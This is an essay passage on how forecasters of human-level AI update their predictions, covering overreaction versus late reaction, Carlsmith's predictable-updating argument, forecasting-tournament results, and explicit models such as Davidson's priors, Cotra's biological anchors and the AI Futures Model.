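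The most serious obstacle is that the same news affects many questions about AI. A single model release can move thousands of people's forecasts about benchmarks, automated coding, AGI and HLMI on the same day. If progress happens to be faster than expected for two years, most of these probabilities will rise together. A thousand forecasters reacting to that one surprise provide little more evidence than a single forecaster about whether luck explains the movement. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for shared news by treating forecasts of the same event as related, but they had 291 events, many of which had little to do with one another.

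### How often a forecast should change

Forecasters can change their estimates often without overreacting. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that someone who follows AI closely should expect to make many small changes. He is writing about the probability that AI will destroy humanity, but his reasoning applies to any probability.

Kwa imagines a probability that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, which follows from the equality above because the initial uncertainty is 0.25 and each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001 of movement. Starting from 20% or 80%, it takes 1,600 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, a forecaster who starts at 50% will make four or five one-point changes a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because evidence comes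 in bursts. He guesses that an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

A commenter named Lawrence objected that everything depends on how the evidence arrives. In his example, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and receives no other evidence until it happens or the ten years are over. In a normal week, her probability falls by about a tenth of a point. Only the catastrophe itself could change it by more than one point, so the expected number of weeks with a change that large is 0.5. Even in a random walk, steps of ten points instead of one would reduce the expected number of changes from 2,500 to 25. The expected movement is 0.25 in all these cases.

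Kwa and Lawrence later agreed in a joint statement that some models of evidence imply a one-point change in most weeks and others do not, but that Lawrence's extreme case almost never applies to a sufficiently capable reasoner. They added that superforecasters do make many small changes, and that rounding off these changes makes their forecasts on near-term questions worse. Most people change their forecasts less often and by larger amounts, partly because they reconsider them only occasionally and partly because their moods vary. Kwa and Lawrence advised against trying to change a forecast every week, because fixating on individual news articles is a poor way to forecast.

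The argument justifies frequent changes, but not large ones. One change of five points produces as much movement as 25 changes of one point. Another commenter had noticed that their probability often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a Bayesian should expect about 100 changes of that size before the question resolves, or ten a year if that takes a decade. The commenter concluded that their probability was moving too much.

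Small changes can also be overreactions. In the experiments, people overreacted specifically to weak evidence, so a forecaster who should move by one point in a given week may move by two. Over a year of such weeks, her total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, would be four times what the evidence justified.

### Records that would settle it

To build a usable record, organizers would have to question the same people at regular intervals, so that forecasters could not choose when to report, and keep every answer. They would need to ask for the probability of a precisely defined event by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, rather than "within ten years".

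They would also need many questions that resolve soon. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the test detected people who overweighted new evidence by 20% in only 23% of samples with 30 independent paths, and in 62% of samples with 100. Questions about AGI alone won't yield a hundred independent outcomes. Short-term questions about benchmark scores, chip sales, court rulings and laws could come closer to that number, especially if spread over several years so that one unusually fast or slow period did not dominate. The results would show whether AI forecasters tend to overreact, but not whether they overreact more when forecasting events decades away.

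The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same expert panel every month, so it could collect such a record by repeating a set of fixed-date questions. Metaculus could build a similar one from the individual histories behind its community predictions, at least for users who update regularly. If either also asked forecasters, before each major result came out, how likely they thought it was, researchers could begin to distinguish overreacting to the newest release from neglecting older ones.

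## The view that forecasters react too late

Forecasters may also change their dates too little and too late. On this view, the AI advances of the early 2020s were foreseeable, and a better forecaster would have changed her dates years before those advances. The large shifts in published forecasts were overdue corrections. If researchers were reacting late in 2023, the survey's old date of 2060 was the mistake, whereas an overreaction would make the new date of 2047 doubtful.

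### Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued that forecasters react too late in April 2022, after a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved about five years earlier. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In his account, the better Bayesian made the same change six years before the others, so her own beliefs can now follow "a random epistemic walk". He wondered whether Metaculus users would do better if they predicted what their own forecast would be in three years.

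In May, DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that can chat, play video games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus date moved earlier by about the same amount again, and Yudkowsky complained a second time. His posts provoked a long argument in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), an essay that criticizes him for sneering at forecasters without publishing forecasts of his own.

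One commenter, Zack M. Davis, thought the six years referred to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. On this reading, Yudkowsky had concluded from AlphaGo that deep learning works, while Metaculus users reached the same conclusion only after seeing the language and image models of 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the complaint about Gato. He argued that Gato only combined components published over the previous few years, so forecasters should have changed their forecasts when those components appeared.

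David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained why he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato appeared. The question requires one system to handle both language and a game, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build that combination, even long after it became possible. Once Gato had been built, he no longer had that doubt. His uncertainty was about what researchers would choose to work on, so knowing about the components could not have settled it. This is a good defense of a large reaction to an unsurprising machine, but it depends on the odd wording of the question and would not justify a similar change in a forecast of HLMI.

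Jotto999 mainly objected that nobody could check whether Yudkowsky had been ahead of the crowd, since he had never published a probability distribution. Yudkowsky answered that his April post had implicitly predicted another move in the same direction within three years, and that the move had come within a month. A commenter called artifex replied that anyone could have predicted it, because the date was so volatile. For the harder Metaculus question, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. At one point in July 2022 the median was June 2036. In September it was July 2043, and later it was March 2038. These swings look more like noise than like steady movement by forecasters toward a conclusion that Yudkowsky had reached long before.

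### What a forecaster should count in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out the complaint more carefully in 2023. *Predictable updating about AI risk* is about the probability that AI escapes human control and destroys humanity, rather than when human-level AI will arrive, but the reasoning applies to both. Carlsmith had noticed that many people became more worried each time a company released an impressive model. That makes sense if AI was improving faster than they had expected, but anyone who had expected such rapid progress should already have been worried.

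In his example, a forecaster is 80% sure that GPT-6, at the time a distant future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If a forecaster says 10% today because a future model is too abstract to frighten her, she is making a mistake she could find without waiting for GPT-6.

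A Bayesian's expected future probability equals her present one, so she can never give more than a 50% chance that her probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The 2023 survey shift, which raised the probability of HLMI by 2047 from about 35% to 50%, is well within this limit, because a Bayesian could have given a rise that large up to a 70% chance in advance.

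The same arithmetic shows which forecasters did react late. Suppose a researcher in the summer of 2022 was 80% sure that a model as good as GPT-4 would appear within a year, and knew that seeing one would raise her probability of HLMI by 2047 to 50%. Her probability should already have been at least 40% (80% of 50%), even if the absence of such a model would have convinced her that HLMI by 2047 was impossible. Anyone who went from 35% to 50% on seeing GPT-4, and who now says that it was obviously coming, is admitting that their 2022 forecast was too low.

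Carlsmith admits that he reacted late himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% probability to catastrophe by 2070 and 65% to the development of the kind of AI that could cause it, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. On reflection, he expected to be far more scared than an 8% risk would warrant when he actually faced machines that surpassed humans in science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He also says that when he tried the language models of early 2023, he felt surprised by abilities he had intellectually expected.

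He warns against keeping an old number to look consistent. Someone whose earlier forecast was far too low should admit the mistake and move fully to their new estimate. A large, late change is therefore evidence against the old forecast, but the new one may still be sound.

It is less clear that the advances were foreseeable. Carlsmith points out that scaling laws for deep learning had been public since 2017, or at the latest 2020, and that a few people had acted on them. But a commenter on his essay recalled that the same evidence had seemed to support late dates for AGI. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth would have to stop. Progress would then slow sharply, unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be closer to six to ten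 months, and developers got more out of their computation than Kaplan's scaling laws had implied. A forecaster who followed the trends closely in 2020 could reasonably have expected a slowdown.

### Steady drift without an error

Yudkowsky's phrase "random epistemic walk" suggests that a good forecaster's next change is as likely to be up as down. Carlsmith calls this a common misconception, one that Yudkowsky's earlier writing avoids, and credits Gregory Lewis, among others, with helping him see why it is wrong. Lewis had replied to Yudkowsky that only the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities must equal her present one. If the possibilities are lopsided, she can expect her probability to move in one direction most of the time.

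Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election in the 2022 French presidential election. She will raise her forecast to 63% if the next piece of news favors him and lower it to 54% if it does not. Her expected forecast is still 60% if the news has a two-in-three chance of favoring him, which is plausible because she already thinks he is the stronger candidate. She will therefore raise her forecast more often than she lowers it, and a run of small rises does not mean that she is reacting too late.

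Forecasts on questions with a deadline drift even more steadily. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and forecasters estimate the chance of at least one zero. That chance starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on, down to 10% before the last roll. Each of these forecasts is correct, and a zero at any point would have raised the probability to 100%.

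Without the deadline, the die shows what happens to forecast dates. The chance of a zero by the seventh roll is 1 − 0.9^7 = 52%, so the median is the seventh roll. After one roll without a zero, the median is the eighth, and after two it is the ninth. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year must move her median one year later for each year in which it does not arrive. Her average date has no such drift before the result is known. For the die, the average is the tenth roll. The first roll has a one in ten chance of being a zero, and otherwise the average moves to the eleventh:

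0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10

From early 2023 to late 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI followed a similar pattern, staying about two years in the future. A correct forecast would do the same if the yearly chance of arrival stayed constant and the system did not arrive, though critics could call it a failure to learn.

Lewis's argument does less to explain the shifts of 2020 to 2023, which moved dates earlier, because the passage of time alone moves them later. A forecaster who thinks an event unlikely should also usually expect further evidence to make her more doubtful, so someone who gives HLMI by 2047 a 35% chance would normally expect that figure to fall.

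Carlsmith illustrates an exception with a boat on a river. The passengers are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, the risk rises to 10%, a rise they could have predicted with 80% confidence. A researcher whose main doubt is that AI progress will stall is in a similar position. Each year without a stall should make her forecast date slightly earlier, and she can predict this change. But the rise in the passengers' risk is small. For a researcher's probability of HLMI by 2047 to rise from 35% to 50% in this way, she must have thought a stall at least 30% likely, and even 30% is enough only if a stall would have ruled out HLMI by that date.

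Lewis also questions whether watching the crowd come round to your view proves that you were the better forecaster. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. An overconfident forecaster gives all ten a 99% chance. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves toward her on nine questions out of ten, and she appears to have been ahead of it every time. Yet her average squared error is worse:

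crowd: (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.090

overconfident forecaster: (9 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 10 = 0.098

The forecaster's one failure lowers her overall score by more than her nine successes raise it. AGI timelines are close to a single question, so someone who expected early dates all along could be an excellent forecaster or an overconfident one who has not yet been proved wrong.

### Whether Metaculus lags from day to day

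Delay that comes from averaging old and new forecasts is easier to measure. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that a Metaculus forecast about a war fell almost every day, and he suspected that old predictions were staying in the average. If many people enter 80% before an event and newcomers enter 10% after it, the combined forecast will fall slowly even though everyone paying attention already agrees.

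*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looks for this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by correlating each day's change in the median prediction with the previous day's change. If the crowd lags behind the news, a rise one day should tend to precede a rise the next.

Across all the questions, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because a few careless predictions can move the forecast on a question that has few of them. On the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was positive, at roughly 0.1, so a rise of one point was followed on average by a further rise of about a tenth of a point. This effect disappeared over two days. The author needed several adjustments to find any momentum and was not fully convinced that it existed.

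The result is evidence that the crowd doesn't take weeks to react to news, but Yudkowsky was complaining about a delay of years. Metaculus users could adjust to every new model within a day and still have misjudged for a decade how the models would progress. We need forecasts whose outcomes are known to detect that kind of error.

### Early forecasts of mathematics and reading

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest such collection of forecasts from before ChatGPT. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

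Four of those outcomes were AI results: scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, a score on QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

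| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is also the one case in which Yudkowsky had committed himself to a number. He and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had been arguing about how predictable AI progress is, and they bet on whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's and seven times the superforecasters', so the win is evidence in his favor, but he too had expected it not to happen. Christiano had warned in 2022, in a comment on Jotto999's essay, that the result of a single bet would be mostly noise.

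The same people overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the amount actually captured. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

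### The panel's forecasts of programming

Forecasters had seen many surprising results by late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated future scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately after the survey closed on December 20.

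The five-year error is less striking because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The panelists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is more demanding than the usual 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

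The longer forecasts suggest where the error came from. The experts' figure for the end of 2026 implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. But their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030, as Forecasting Research Institute reports, and getting from 3.4 hours to eight by then would take a doubling only every two years or more. The typical expert thus seems to have accepted the current trend for the rest of the year and then expected it to slow abruptly. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. (Medians of separate questions need not fit together exactly, but a difference this large is hard to explain that way.)

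### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compared many such forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

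His evidence includes revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

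The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd quotes AI Impacts' fourth survey, conducted in December 2024, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

He is open about his other errors too. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and the other two were far too low. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 seems to be on track, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

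The comparison is informal. The panel's organizers chose its questions in advance, which protects those results from cherry-picking, but Todd picked the mathematics example after OpenAI had published its solution. The company leaders mostly made public statements without probabilities, so nobody can score them the same way as the panel's forecasts. A rule that allows 18 months for a six-month promise is also generous. Todd's ranking of the groups does not hold on every question. For example, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on the time horizon. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

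One well-informed group was not generally late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
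| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their FrontierMath forecast was far better than the one Todd made months later, so a good forecast of that benchmark was possible at the time.

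### How many separate errors these are

Better language models raised all four AI results in the 2022 tournament together. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, which is too small to put down to bad luck. In the extreme case, AI would reach the other three scores whenever it won Olympiad gold by 2025, so the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%. The superforecasters would still have forecast poorly, but they would have made one error rather than four.

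Todd's explanation of his own misses shows how a sensible forecaster can be wrong on many questions at once. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable if the two were equally likely. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low, though they would all have been too high if it had faded. He also mistakenly thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

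Misses in different years are better evidence of slow reaction, because forecasters had time to learn from them. Professional forecasters expected too little of language models in 2021 and again in 2022, and the expert panel did so in late 2025 and in the spring of 2026. By then the earlier errors were well known, and forecasters who had learned from them should have been about as likely to guess too high as too low. If all four forecasts had been equally likely to miss in either direction, all would be too low one time in sixteen. With so few rounds, and with accurate forecasts from the AI Digest survey in between, this supports the view that forecasters react too late but doesn't prove it. The evidence is strongest against forecasters who kept expecting a trend to break soon after each survey.

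A forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores can still give a reasonable date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) if they also overestimate how much those scores matter for ordinary work. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI soon and those who expected it later scored about equally well.

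Some forecasters cannot use that defense. A machine that can do every task better than human workers should be able to do what the best mathematicians do, so anyone who expected a Millennium Prize problem to stay unsolved until 2054 presumably expected HLMI no earlier than that. OpenAI's solution came out 28 years before that date. These forecasters must now either move their HLMI date earlier or decide that solving famous problems is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work than they had assumed.

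## The view that forecasts can be derived from explicit models

When an AI does something that researchers had thought was decades away, most forecasters rely on intuition to decide how far to move their date for HLMI. A few have instead written down a calculation that derives a date from stated assumptions, so other people can check which input or equation caused a revision. Three calculations published since 2020 show how much of a forecast can be derived this way.

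### Repeated trials

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) assumes almost nothing about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if we know only that N trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + 2). AI research began in earnest at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. If each year without AGI counts as a failed trial, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and the rule gives a 1/67, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2022. But applied at the time of the conference, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

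Davidson therefore chooses a more sensible chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/m, then after n failures

P(success in the next trial) = 1 / (m + n)

He mostly uses this version, but he can also make the estimate respond less to failure. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 in the basic version, but only to 1/110 in a less responsive one.

To find the chance of AGI within k years, we multiply the chances of failure for each year and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

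P(AGI within k years) = k / (m + n + k − 1)

With m = 300, 65 past failures and the 15 years from 2022 to 2036, the probability is 15/379, or 4%, which matches Davidson's central estimate. It would be 8.4% with m = 100 and 1.4% with m = 1,000.

Nobody can measure m, so Davidson estimated it from how long other ambitious projects had taken, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Which of these categories AGI resembles is a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI notes that the choice makes a very large difference to the result.

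A trial also need not be a year. Davidson considered two other definitions, which gave higher probabilities of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the computation of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Giving each definition equal weight, and allowing for some refinements, he arrived at 8% by 2036. His median was later than 2100.

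Hardly any news can change this forecast. In the calendar version, another year without AGI lowers the yearly chance from 1/365 to 1/366, and the release of GPT-4 has no effect. The computation version responds to spending, since a tenfold larger training run counts as about 231 trials, but it does not depend on what the resulting system can do. Davidson calls this a weakness of the method, but it also makes the method useful as a baseline, because anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much above 8% must have some other reason for doing so.

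### Computation measured against the brain

An older approach estimates how much computation a human brain performs and asks when machines will match it. According to a short history of this approach by AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has predicted 2028 since 2001.

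In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, turned this idea into a much more detailed model called biological anchors. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defines that impact as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

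Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her main anchors assumed a neural network that performs about as much computation as a human brain. They differed in how long the network must work on a task before getting feedback, from seconds to years. Longer tasks require more computation per training example. Another anchor counted the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

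She then forecast how much computation developers could use each year, from three trends: rising spending, cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms. Multiplying them gives the growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. In simplified form, the calculation is

years until the system = log(required ÷ available) / log(yearly growth factor)

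The full model produced a median of about 2050. It included a 20% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would not be enough, which made the median later.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

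Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top ones were not reactions to news. She had previously pictured a system that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers could soon build the more general system. If an AI scientist is ten years of work away, and automated researchers make that work ten times faster, it would take one year.

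This lower bar also changed an important input. Cotra had assumed that a transformative system must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training on long, expensive tasks. Automating AI research might not require such efficient learning, so training on short tasks became more plausible. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that the computation needed would be about what it takes to train a scaled-up language model, and she allowed for research investment to rise as AI became profitable.

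Observations came further down the list. Progress in deep learning had not stalled in two years, which made her modestly more confident. Some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected, but she was unsure how much that should count. Finally, she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

Cotra calculated that raising her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% implies a likelihood ratio of about 3, which covers both new evidence and her further thinking. Bayes' rule doesn't account for the further thinking, because it assumes that people already know what follows from their beliefs. A forecaster who discovers an overlooked consequence of her own model should change her forecast date even without news.

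Her numbers were also less firm than a calculation suggests. She wrote that her probabilities bounced around and that she would have given meaningfully different ones on different days. She saw a motive to revise too little, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. She also saw pressure toward earlier dates, because most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI early and had criticized her dates as too late.

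### One wrong input

The model's largest error was in its forecast of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. The forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were fairly close, but Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, compared with 3.0 times in the later data.

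Her main evidence was a 2020 paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an older program had halved every 16 months, a yearly gain of about 1.7 times. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something so broad. Later research showed that progress was faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment was in the wrong direction.

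In the simplified formula, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the gap is about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion), and effective compute is expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 1.7 times (the image-recognition paper) | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
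| 3.0 times (later data) | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| 3.0 times, with later data on computation too | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

These dates are only illustrative, but Crox found something similar when he put the new data into a more complete model, Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's approach, which includes AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's numbers moved that model's median from 2043 to 2030.

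Critics at the time had mostly attacked the anchors. Yudkowsky distrusted them and expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant, much as fitting trends would not have shown when airplanes would become possible. In Astral Codex Ten's judgment, no such method had appeared by early 2026, although Yudkowsky had been right that the date was too late. The anchors turned out to matter little, because at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the required computation moves the date by less than two years.

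The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, mostly assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten considers this complaint misplaced, since every forecast has background assumptions, but agrees with the broader point that one or two rough guesses can determine the result. Nostalgebraist also noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on very little. Cotra had acknowledged this, writing that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

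Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that the model treated such inputs as single numbers instead of ranges. Its forecast therefore looked too certain, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters had come to consider likely by 2026. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

### Extending measurements of AI itself

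AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that forecasters no longer needed to use the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI requires, because they could extrapolate from measurements of AI systems. Its AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks an AI can complete. Forecasters decide how long the horizon must be for an Automated Coder, count the doublings needed, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.

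In April 2026 the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 10.4 more times. At four months per doubling, that would take until the autumn of 2029.

The full model changes this simple extrapolation in three ways:

- Spending on computation and the number of researchers may grow more slowly, which would slow the trend.
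- AI may speed up AI research, which would accelerate it.
- Each doubling may be easier than the last. An AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one.

To include the first two effects, the model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute rather than the date, and simulates how fast effective compute grows. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and its median is the middle arrival date across those runs. For the period after the Automated Coder arrives, it also simulates how quickly AI acquires research taste and how much the resulting AI researchers speed up progress toward TED-AI.

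Only some of the inputs come from data. The AI Futures Project calls the rest "intuitive guesses" and lets visitors to its website change them. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in December 2025 that he did not know whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

### What moved the dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* did not come from a model. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team began in January 2024, and the first revision Lifland attributes to the group's timelines model came in December 2024. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. He had found the modeling argument convincing, but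 suspected this was because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

AI Futures Project's next model, in December 2025, put the automation of coding about five years later than the old model had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less. The group attributes about one year of the change to slower expected growth in computation and staff, and about another year to researchers' need for computation to run experiments, which the old model had left out. Slower measured progress explained little of the change, so most of it came from rethinking the model.

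Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but in this case he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's later date. He also mentioned private information that made him expect his next revision to be toward an earlier date. A Bayesian who expects to revise a probability in a particular direction should revise it at once. This need not hold for a median, but his plan was simply to wait a month or more for further information.

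The revision came in April 2026 and moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The reasons AI Futures Project gives fall into three groups.

| Kind of reason | What changed |
|---|---|
| New data | METR's revised set of tasks; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6; annualized revenue above $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
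| Re-estimated trend | Doubling time of the horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) |
| Changed judgment | Horizon required for an Automated Coder cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo); some weight on company researchers who still expected automation soon |

Kokotajlo cut the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. We can estimate the effect of that cut with the simple extrapolation. From 1.5 hours, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the wait to 41.5 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine months of the total reduction of about 24, or a quarter to a third, depending on which change we make first. The full model would divide the reduction differently.

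The impression may have been good evidence. If a model with a horizon of an hour or two is already very useful to programmers, an Automated Coder may need a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo had thought. But no equation derives the horizon an Automated Coder needs from how impressive a model seems, so he could as easily have chosen two years or six months. When a reader suggested that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models generally seemed, and slightly sensitive to the opinions of people at AI companies, the group agreed that this was basically right.

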